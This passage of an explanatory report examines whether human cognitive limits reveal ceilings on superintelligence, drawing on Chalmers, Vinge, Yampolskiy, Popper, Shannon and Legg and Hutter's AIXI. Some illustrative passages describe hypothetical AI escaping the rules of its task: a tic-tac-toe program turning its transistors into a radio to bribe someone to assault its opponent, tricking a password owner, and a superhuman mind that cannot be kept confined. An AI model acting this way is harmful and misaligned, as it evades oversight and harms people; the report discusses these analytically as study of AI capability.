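# Can the limits of human cognition tell us the limits of superintelligence?

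## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks of interest. This report is about how far beyond people such a system could go, and whether anything we know about human minds helps answer that question. Much of the debate about superintelligence is instead about when it might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Relevant evidence comes from mathematics, physics, psychology, economics and AI research.

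Nobody today can reliably name the winner of an election ten years away. A superintelligence might be able to, by noticing patterns that people miss. Or the facts that will settle the result may not exist yet, in which case a cleverer forecaster would do no better than people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. They think forecasting has a large irreducible error, meaning error that no method can remove with the information available, and that people are already close to that limit. Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, admits in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that he has found no decisive refutation, though by then the best programs were roughly as good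 as the best human forecasters.

### Superintelligence and how it might come about

"Greatly exceeds" is vague. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers makes it easier to picture by distinguishing AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human from AI that is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He counts only the second as superintelligence. The distinction matters here because a limit could fall between the two levels, so that machines come to outdo every living person by a modest margin but get no further.

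Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the comparison makes sense, because they think intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) with an analogy to physical size. People can argue about whether a forty-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible definition. Chalmers's argument can do without a single thing called intelligence. It works as long as some ability, such as programming, helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, and other abilities we care about tend to rise with it. Defining superintelligence by tasks has a similar advantage, because we can ask about chess, medical diagnosis and elections separately, and the answers may differ.

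When people imagine AI becoming superintelligent, most have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The term therefore implies nothing about how far the process goes.

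The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines would leave human intelligence far behind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

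Chalmers restated the argument step by step and found that it depends mostly on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that thesis is false, the explosion may not happen. He names three "structural obstacles" that could impede it and discusses local maxima alongside them. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) lists all four together.

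- Limits in intelligence space: people are already at or near the highest level of intelligence that is possible.
- Failure to take off: higher levels exist, but people are not intelligent enough to build the first system that reaches one.
- Diminishing returns: each generation of AI improves on the last by less. Chalmers's example is a gain of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. If the halving went on forever, all the gains together would compound to only about 21 percent above the starting point.
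- Local maxima: a designer who works by small changes can reach a point where every small change makes the system worse, even though much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this less likely to be fatal, since a designer can also spot a promising design some distance away and jump to it.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later paper against the singularity hypothesis explains that bottlenecks can have much the same effect. AI progress depends on improvements in search, computation, storage and other components, and one that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest.

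Chalmers also lists ways the process could stop that have nothing to do with how much intelligence is possible. A disaster or a shortage of resources could end it. People might decide against building more capable systems, or the systems themselves might be disinclined to build successors. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation, or a motive to prevent the process.

### Ceilings, plateaus and headroom

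Because progress can stop for such different reasons, we need to distinguish a ceiling from a plateau. A ceiling is a level of ability that a given process or kind of system cannot pass. A plateau is a period in which measured ability stops rising, whether or not the system has reached a ceiling. If a government banned all further AI research, it would cause a plateau, but we would learn nothing from that about any ceiling.

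Plateaus can also come from the way we measure. Ord describes a system that gets more and more reliable at some kind of task until it makes no mistakes. Its progress levels off at 100 if we graph the percentage of correct answers, but rises to infinity if we graph the average time between mistakes. Neither graph shows whether the system could handle harder tasks.

People who expect a ceiling often point out that exponential growth always levels off eventually. Alexander agrees in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and gives the example of an epidemic, in which total cases climb steeply and then flatten. But they can flatten at a hundred or a hundred million, so we can know that a curve will flatten without knowing how high it will be when it does.

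Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Some tasks have none. An adult who knows tic-tac-toe plays it perfectly, and nobody can predict a fair coin toss better than chance. Chess turned out to have a great deal of headroom, since machines now play far better than any person.

The amount of headroom also depends on what we count as human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind trained people, preferably working in teams and with simple automated tools. This is a higher bar than one expert working alone, so it leaves less room for a machine to do better.

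### Three claims about the ceiling

With these terms in hand, we can separate three claims that people often run together.

1. The argument from human limits: the best humans cannot do X. Therefore nothing can do X.
2. The argument from no special level: nothing special happens at the human level of ability. Therefore no ceiling is near that level.
3. The argument from ignorance of the ceiling: nobody has yet seen self-improvement run its course. Therefore nobody can know in advance where it would stop.

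The argument from human limits moves from "humans cannot do this" to "no system can do this", a step this report calls the transfer of a limit. The step is valid only if whatever stops humans would stop every other system too. Narayanan and Kapoor give a case where it would not. They say that machines dramatically outperform people at chess because people are slow, and slowness is a limitation of people rather than of chess. For elections, they offer a cause that would also limit machines, since the events themselves are partly random. This makes their argument more careful than one based on human limits alone, but whether it works depends on how random elections are and how close people have come to the best possible forecast. Their claim is also about particular tasks, and in the same essay they accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely.

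The argument from no special level usually appeals to evolution. Chalmers writes that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached or come close to an upper bound on intelligence. The AI Futures Project makes a related point about data efficiency, which is how much a system can learn from a given amount of experience. They say that if there is a limit, they have no prior reason to put it in any particular place, and certainly not at the human level.

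This argument needs a premise about why human ability is where it is. If a hiker stops partway up a mountain because night has fallen, her campsite is poor evidence about where the summit is. If she stops because the ground ahead is too steep to climb, her campsite is much better evidence, at least about how far anyone can get on foot. The premise needed here is that whatever set the human level (perhaps the energy a brain uses or the size of a skull at birth) is unrelated to whatever sets the ceiling. A second premise is that the ceiling could lie anywhere in a wide range, so finding it just above us would be a coincidence. Without the second premise, we can conclude only that we have no reason to put the ceiling near the human level, though it could still be there.

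Both arguments extrapolate from what we have observed at or below the human level to systems that nobody has observed. The argument from human limits is that people have not managed X, so more capable systems will not manage it either. The argument from no special level is that ability has risen as far as humans without meeting a barrier, so it will probably rise a good deal further.

The argument from ignorance of the ceiling avoids extrapolating in either direction, but it assumes that nothing we could learn beforehand, whether from a proof, a law of physics, an experiment or the record of past predictions, would narrow down the answer. Ord comes close to part of this when he argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, measuring the returns to AI research over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he still counts such measurements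 as limited evidence. Someone who says the ceiling is unknowable may mean that we cannot locate it exactly or that we cannot say anything about it at all, and these claims need very different support. For example, a law of physics might show that no computer can exceed a certain speed while leaving open where, below that speed, progress would stop.

### Which ceiling?

So far "the ceiling" has stood for a single level. Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling that self-improving AI might run into.

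- The limits of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose an unbalanced game. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from heaps, some starting positions are lost for whoever moves first if the opponent knows the right method. Being more intelligent does not help.
- The limits of intelligence per unit of resource. A system with the best possible hardware and algorithms might still get smarter if it had more energy and matter. Our solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, so if it takes many stars to run the most intelligent systems, nobody will be running one soon.
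- The limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, just as the best possible computer built from vacuum tubes would be no match for a modern phone.
- The limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network, the kind of learning program behind today's leading AI systems, may be far below the best program that could run on the same computer. Think of someone who looks up words by reading a dictionary from the first page. They can learn to read faster, but they will do much better if they open the book in the middle and keep halving the pages that remain.
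- The limits of training data. A system that has read every book on baking may still lack information about how dough feels when it is ready, because bakers seldom write it down.
- Earlier stalls. The process may stop before any of these points because of some limitation in the AI it started from. Chalmers's discussion of brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer, suggests an example. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation is only a better copy of the same brain. If researchers had no other way to improve it, they would end up with a system that thinks about as well as the person they copied, though perhaps faster.

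These ceilings can be at very different heights, so a claim about "the ceiling" is unclear until we know which one the speaker means. Two researchers could both be right if one says the ceiling is close, thinking of neural networks trained on existing text, and the other says it is far away, thinking of the best computer that physics permits.

The choice also determines what counts as evidence. A mathematical proof can show that a task is impossible for any reasoner, whatever its hardware. Repeated poor results from one type of neural network might point to a limit of that algorithm or its data, but they would be weak evidence about what other designs could do.

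Anyone who claims that no system could beat human forecasters also has to say what information each side gets. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible, they mean that it limits every forecaster, however intelligent. But error is irreducible only relative to the information available. If a system could interview every voter the week before an election, its best possible forecast would be better than that of a system that only reads the news.

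The same ambiguity affects predictions about self-improvement. Ord notes that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If the process ran out of useful training data first, the result could be far less capable. Two explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels of capability.

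## Can a mind predict one smarter than itself?

The argument from ignorance of the ceiling depends on the claim that no evidence available today could show where self-improvement would stop. The usual reason given is that we can't predict a superintelligence because nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. This is partly right, but it rules out fewer predictions than people often suppose.

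The question began as a problem for novelists, who have to come up with any brilliant idea they show a character having. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety reference website Arbital, opens with Vinge's account of this.

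Authors can partly get around this by taking longer than the character does. A crime writer may spend months arranging clues that the detective puts together in a minute. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some deeper way. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A patient author could portray a weakly superhuman character, because slow work can eventually catch up with fast work, but a strongly superhuman character would be harder to portray.

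### The argument from chess

Arbital's article restates the novelist's problem using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, cannot predict all its moves. The general version, called Vinge's principle, is that we cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than us will do, because if we could, we would be that smart ourselves.

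The argument works in chess because playing well consists entirely of choosing the right moves. It would fail for sprinting, because a spectator who could predict a champion's every step would still be slow. Most of the abilities that matter for superintelligence are more like chess. For example, someone who could predict a mathematician's next proof word for word could write the proof themselves.

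But the argument assumes that the predictor has no help. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can predict its moves by running the copy, and a person with enough time could do the same calculations on paper. Either could then play as well as Deep Blue without understanding chess any better than before. So Vinge's principle applies only to what we can predict from our own understanding in a reasonable time.

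The argument is also about predicting all of Deep Blue's moves. A beginner can often guess the next move, for example when Deep Blue has only one legal move or can safely capture a queen. But this may not help much, since a player who copies 39 of Deep Blue's moves can still lose by getting the fortieth wrong.

An agent can surprise us without being smarter than us. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes how a program that is less competent than a person overall might still find strategies we didn't expect, because it searches among options that people find hard to search. Most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be read this way, so they are weak evidence that a program has passed the human level.

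### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

A weak player facing Deep Blue has little idea what it will do on move twenty but can be almost certain of losing. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which means not knowing which actions a smarter agent will take while still expecting it to reach its goal. The Arbital article rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

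We can be surer of the result than of the moves that produce it. The article explains this with an imaginary second program, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and will probably beat RandomBlue, because its moves are random.

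The difference is clearest when you have some opinion about which moves are good and the program makes one you thought unlikely. If RandomBlue does this, you can relax, since you probably thought the move was unlikely because it looked bad. You have reason to worry if Deep Blue does it, because Deep Blue chooses the move that it estimates will give it the best chance of winning. It rated this move above every other legal move, including the one you thought was best, so the move is probably stronger than you realized.

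A player with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end, so their beliefs about the moves would determine their beliefs about the result. People can't do this, so they must predict the result from other evidence, mainly the program's goal and its past performance.

If we don't know an agent's goal, we can't say what result it will bring about, though we may still be able to tell that it is competent. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine was for, we could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently and that something very intelligent designed them.

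Even when we know the goal, we may not know whether anyone could reach it. Deep Blue would lose from a hopeless position, just as an ideal reasoner would lose the unbalanced games of Nim that Ord describes. In chess we can at least recognize most hopeless positions, and no result is better than a win. But if we ask a superintelligence to design a battery, we can expect its design to be better than ours without knowing whether the battery will store 10 percent more energy or ten times more. Under Vingean uncertainty, we can be confident that the system will do well relative to what is possible, but we can't infer how much is possible.

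For some tasks, the result is as hard to predict as the steps that lead to it. If we asked a superintelligence who would win an election ten years from now, anyone who could reliably predict its answer could make the forecast themselves. We might expect its answer to be at least as good as ours, but we wouldn't know beforehand what it would be or how much better it would be than ours.

### From tic-tac-toe to the real world

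How much we can say about a smarter agent also depends on the setting. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a setting if we can't imagine or search through all the options open to it there. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that no agent is uncontainable in it, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

Chess has far too many possible games for anyone to search, so a strong program will find moves that we miss. But because we know all the rules, we can say what even the best program will never do. It won't move a rook diagonally, and it can't force checkmate with only a king.

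In the real world we often can't rule things out like this. A rich domain is a setting whose known rules don't let us put firm bounds on what a clever agent could achieve. Even an ordinary game can become one, because a chess player could try to distract a human opponent or bribe her to lose. Arbital gives a more far-fetched example, in which a tic-tac-toe program uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face. The guarantee of a draw in tic-tac-toe doesn't cover actions outside the rules of the game.

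Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds the condition that a problem is rich only if more computing power keeps leading to better solutions. Guessing a long random password is hard but not rich. A wrong guess gives no hint about how close it was, so a far more intelligent guesser might do no better than we would. It might do much better by tricking the owner into revealing the password, but then it is solving a problem about human psychology, which is rich.

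Cognitive uncontainability has a strong form, in which the agent knows rules of the domain that we don't. *Strong uncontainability*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates it by asking how someone from the 10th century would expect people in the 20th century to cool their houses. They might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, or recognize one as a solution from its blueprint, because they didn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor. If a superintelligence knew things about the world that we don't, we might be equally unable to recognize its best plans.

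Whether we could understand such a plan once someone explained it to us is a separate question. Some philosophers claim that human minds are universal, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. The essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view, that human cognitive abilities are extraordinarily limited. This dispute has limited bearing on prediction, because people in the 10th century had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th and could presumably have learned how an air conditioner works, but that didn't help them foresee it.

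The same comparison is one of the main arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. If people with the same biology could fall so far behind in a thousand years, we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. The article also gives a reason specific to the domain of human psychology, which is complicated and only partly understood. The ways others found to exploit it have often surprised people, so we should expect more surprises.

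Some domains, however, seem to be well understood. We know the rules of chemistry very precisely, and we know how they arise from the behavior of molecules, so we have good reason to think that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations, offers weaker evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible. If it were possible, aliens could have reached us more easily, and their absence would be harder to explain.

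The comparison with the 10th century is a good warning, but it doesn't show that every limit we believe in will turn out to be too low. A 10th-century reader of Euclid could have known that no later civilization would find the largest prime number, because Euclid had proved that there isn't one. Alchemists of the period who hoped to make gold from lead overestimated what chemistry could do. People lacked a good way to tell which of their beliefs about the limits of technology were sound. We are probably better at this than they were, at least in chemistry, but we have less reason to be confident about human psychology.

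### Yampolskiy's proof and what it leaves open

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to prove Vinge's principle formally. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. He offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be unpredictable in this sense.

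1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

This argument extends the Deep Blue argument beyond chess and has the same limitations. Step 2 works only if the person makes the predictions without a copy of the system. Step 3 works only if the decisions include tasks at which the superintelligence is better than the person, because someone could match it at tic-tac-toe without being as intelligent.

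Under those conditions, the proof is sound. It refutes the supposition that a person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes, but this shows only that there is at least one decision the person can't predict. The person may still be able to predict others. Yampolskiy accepts that we may be able to predict a superintelligence statistically, with better results than random guessing.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise should be proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The proof doesn't support this. In tic-tac-toe, the gap could be enormous with no surprise, so the amount of surprise must also depend on the richness of the domain.

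The proof is even less of an obstacle to other kinds of knowledge. Its contradiction depends on the fact that anyone who could predict all the superintelligence's decisions could also make them. Knowledge that wouldn't let us act like the superintelligence creates no such contradiction. A weak chess player can know that an engine is trying to win, will probably succeed and won't make an illegal move, but none of this would help the player beat a grandmaster. Similarly, someone with none of the superintelligence's abilities could know that no machine will ever do a certain thing. Vinge's principle and Yampolskiy's proof therefore don't prevent us from knowing where a ceiling is, but they don't help us find it either, so any claim about a ceiling needs its own evidence.

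Yampolskiy's review of earlier work includes a real example of a process whose overall pattern can be predicted even though its details can't. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. For some rules, the only way to find out exactly what the grid will look like after a million steps is to run them all. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale behavior of some such systems from a simplified description that ignored the small details.

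### Could everything after superintelligence be unknowable?

Vinge made a broader claim than the one Yampolskiy tried to prove. He wrote that science fiction writers who thought carefully about the future increasingly "felt an opaque wall" across it. He argued that the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he called the Singularity, would make us discard our old models. On a strong reading, we can know nothing in advance about the world after that point, not even how capable the machines will become.

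The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to this in a 1998 collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He pointed out that knowing little about that world doesn't mean we can't learn about it. If we believed we couldn't, we would have no reason to try to make things go well, because we couldn't anticipate the consequences of anything we did now.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, he expected that we could use economic theory to predict some of their behavior. He thought we might predict a great deal from the values of the people who build the first one, provided that they make no serious mistake in giving it those values.

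These predictions aren't equally secure. The first depends partly on a guess that a superintelligence would want to spread, but the part about light speed depends only on physics. The last depends on a condition that may well not hold. But Bostrom needs only one well-supported prediction to refute the claim that nothing can be known, and the speed limit is a good candidate.

Vinge's own essay isn't consistent with the strong reading either. He predicts that progress after the Singularity will be much faster and that people will not be able to keep a superhuman mind confined. In the same collection of comments, the futurist Anders Sandberg complains that many discussions end when someone says we cannot predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as religious discussions can end with an appeal to the will of God.

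### Popper on predicting what we will learn

Vinge's principle compares two minds at the same time, while the philosopher Karl Popper considered what one civilization can know of its own future. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he criticized theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have discovered laws that history must follow. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (Richard McDonough, 2021) sets out the five-step version of his argument from the 1957 preface.

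1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot use rational or scientific methods to predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957 and would not have been a future discovery.

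Popper admitted that this wasn't a logical proof. He said he had one elsewhere, and he published it in 1982. By his description, it shows that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If the proof works, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

But the example of the internet supports a weaker claim than step 2, that we can't know the content of a discovery before we make it. We might still know how fast a field is moving without knowing what the next advance will be. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, based partly on the steady rate at which computer hardware had improved for decades. The forecast may be wrong, but he could make it without knowing how to build such a machine.

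We can also know a limit on future knowledge without knowing what that knowledge will be. Popper seems to have accepted this. According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on the earlier text of the book, he held that every law of nature can be written as a statement that something can't happen. The law of conservation of energy, for example, means that no future invention, whatever it is, will be a perpetual motion machine. Similarly, Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that there is a maximum rate for sending reliable messages over a noisy line, long before engineers knew how to get close to it.

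Popper's argument does defeat other supposed limits. McDonough discusses Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of resources and face mass starvation. His limit held only if farming methods didn't improve much, so it relied on an unstated prediction about what people would fail to discover, and he couldn't have known what they would later learn about producing food and managing land. The ban on perpetual motion doesn't depend on such a prediction. Better farming was enough to get around Malthus's limit, but an inventor would have to overturn a well-tested law of physics to build a perpetual motion machine. The ban might still be wrong, since scientists sometimes revise their theories.

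We can also ask of any proposed ceiling on AI whether it assumes that people or machines will fail to discover something. A limit on how much any computer could calculate with a given amount of energy need not assume this. But a prediction that self-improvement will stop at a particular level because researchers will run out of ways to improve their algorithms does assume it, since it depends on which algorithms are still undiscovered and how hard they are to find. Popper's argument is a strong objection to that prediction, and knowing an outer limit would not answer it.

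Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under specified conditions, and people can make the same kind of prediction about self-improvement. Chalmers's calculation of what happens if each gain is half the previous one is an example. Whether gains will shrink that way depends on research that nobody has done.

A prediction can also change what happens. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx, learn about the weaknesses he described and act to prevent the revolution he expected. A published claim that AI progress will stall for lack of some resource could likewise lead researchers to look for a substitute.

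### What we can know about a stronger mind

Lower bounds on what a smarter mind can do are often easier to find than upper bounds. *Advanced agent properties* points out that an AI at least as good as human civilization at choosing actions could use any tactic a human can think of. So if we can think of a way to break into a building or persuade a voter, we should assume that such an AI could do it too. This gives us a minimum for what the AI can do, but only if we have already established how good it is. We would need to test a real system to establish that, and a system that outdoes us at nearly every task might still have a few weak spots.

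| | What we can know | What we cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Some easy or forced moves, and that it will not break rules it has no way of breaking | Every move, unless we can run a copy of the system |
| Outcomes | That it will probably reach a goal we know about, if the goal is achievable and it has done well at similar tasks | The answer to a question that is too hard for us, or whether an untested goal is achievable |
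| Upper bounds | Limits that follow from mathematics or from a complete set of rules, and, less certainly, limits from physics | Where progress will stop below those limits, if that depends on future discoveries |
| Lower bounds | That it can do at least what people can do, on tasks where tests show it is at least as good | How far above that minimum its abilities go |

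## Mathematical limits that bind every possible mind

Mathematical proofs establish some upper bounds on what a smarter mind could do. A theorem about every possible computer program covers programs that nobody has written yet, so we can learn some of a superintelligence's limits before anyone builds one. But every theorem has conditions, and people sometimes draw conclusions about AI that go well beyond them.

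### A ceiling known decades in advance

The limit that the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 for noisy lines can be written as a formula. For the most commonly studied kind of noise, it is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity of the line in bits per second, B is the width of the band of frequencies it carries, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a band 3,000 hertz wide and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second. Below that rate, a sender with the right code can make errors as rare as they like. Above it, no code can do this.

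Shannon proved that good codes exist by showing that codes chosen at random would work well on average, but decoding a random one would have taken far too much computation to be practical. Engineers first came close to the limit in 1993, when Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented codes that needed less than a quarter more signal power than the theoretical minimum. By 2001 other researchers had simulated a code that needed less than 1 percent more.

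Anyone who read Shannon's paper could tell where progress in coding would stop, 45 years before any system came close to that limit. This is a clear counterexample to the strongest version of the argument from ignorance of the ceiling. Engineers could also measure their best systems in the same units as the limit, so they knew how much room for improvement remained.

Shannon's limit depends on the bandwidth, though. By the late 1990s, telephone modems ran at about 33,000 bits per second, close to the capacity of the band that phone calls use. DSL then carried millions of bits per second over the same copper wires by using a much wider band, as Shannon's theorem allows. Anyone who had taken the old figure as a limit on copper wire would have been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

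### The most intelligent agent possible

To prove a ceiling on intelligence as a whole, we need a precise definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define a number that measures this ability.

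In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent acts repeatedly, and the environment responds each time with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that nearly any game, test or problem can take this form.

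The formula for the intelligence of an agent π (the Greek letter is just a label) is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. In words, we take the agent's expected reward in each environment, give simpler environments more weight, and add everything up. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

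Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

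The measure has a maximum because the rewards in any environment add up to at most 1, and so do the weights on the environments. AIXI, an agent Hutter first described in 2000, reaches this maximum. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with what has happened so far. It then works through the possible futures under the remaining programs, giving shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

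No computer can run AIXI. To find K for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish. Some quantities that no program can compute exactly can still be approximated by a program that keeps revising its answer and gets steadily closer. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI's choices can't be approximated this way, partly because no such program can always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. A program of this kind does exist for an agent that is within some small margin of the best, but it gives no signal when its answer has become good enough.

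Computers can't run AIXI, but a companion paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), shows that programs can score as close to the maximum as we like without reaching it. The proof uses a hypothetical program that looks up AIXI's first k actions in a stored table, with k so large that later rewards hardly matter. The proof shows that a suitable table exists but not how to fill it in.

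### Does a maximum rule out an explosion?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter observes that an upper limit on intelligence seems at first to make an intelligence explosion impossible. He imagines a world where the only thing to do is play tic-tac-toe. Once its inhabitants played perfectly, they couldn't become more intelligent, however fast their computers became. A world of chess would also have a best strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. No real computer can do that, so chess players could keep improving without ever reaching the limit.

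But whether the improvement looks bounded depends on the scale. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and a program's intelligence, I, rises steadily toward it. Hutter points out that we could instead measure the program by 1/(1 − I). A program at 0.9 then scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. As I approaches 1, the new score grows without limit, yet both scales rank the same programs in the same order.

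Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because adding 0.001 to a program's intelligence makes it only slightly better, whatever its starting level. The second scale, 1/(1 − I), is more informative for other purposes, such as Ord's example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. If I is the share of steps the system gets right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps per mistake. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right will complete a 100-step job without a mistake about 37 percent of the time, and one that gets 99.9 percent right will do so about 90 percent of the time. Hutter allows that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which ones survive.

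### How close are people to the maximum?

Even if intelligence has a maximum, people could be far below it. Nobody knows where people fall on Legg and Hutter's scale. *Universal Intelligence* notes that much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning programs. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating scores by testing agents on a random sample of environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes a preliminary attempt at a practical test.

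Hutter considers whether people are already close to the top. Machines with enormous computing power would then be more intelligent than us, but not incomprehensibly so. He notes that behavior once called irrational often turns out to be rational when we consider the right goal, so we may be better at achieving our goals than we think. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he writes. He doubts it because he knows of no good argument that humans should be near the top of even the biological scale, which is a version of the argument from no special level. Although Hutter had an exact definition of the most intelligent possible agent, he couldn't determine from it how far intelligence can exceed ours.

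The definition is also less objective than it looks, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language we write it in or, more precisely, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Leike and Hutter showed that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum if we choose the right reference machine. We design this machine so that the shortest programs describe a world that gives zero reward forever to anyone who departs from that agent's behavior. AIXI can score close to the minimum if we design it for one machine and test it on another.

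Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects any use of Occam's razor to define intelligence.

AIXI's score is also an average over all environments, so another agent can beat it in a particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start out knowing a lot about Earth will do better here, and that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car driven by AIXI. With a badly chosen weighting, AIXI may never learn to act optimally, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence, but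 the bound applies only to this average, not to how good a system could get at medical diagnosis or election forecasting.

### Questions that no program can always answer

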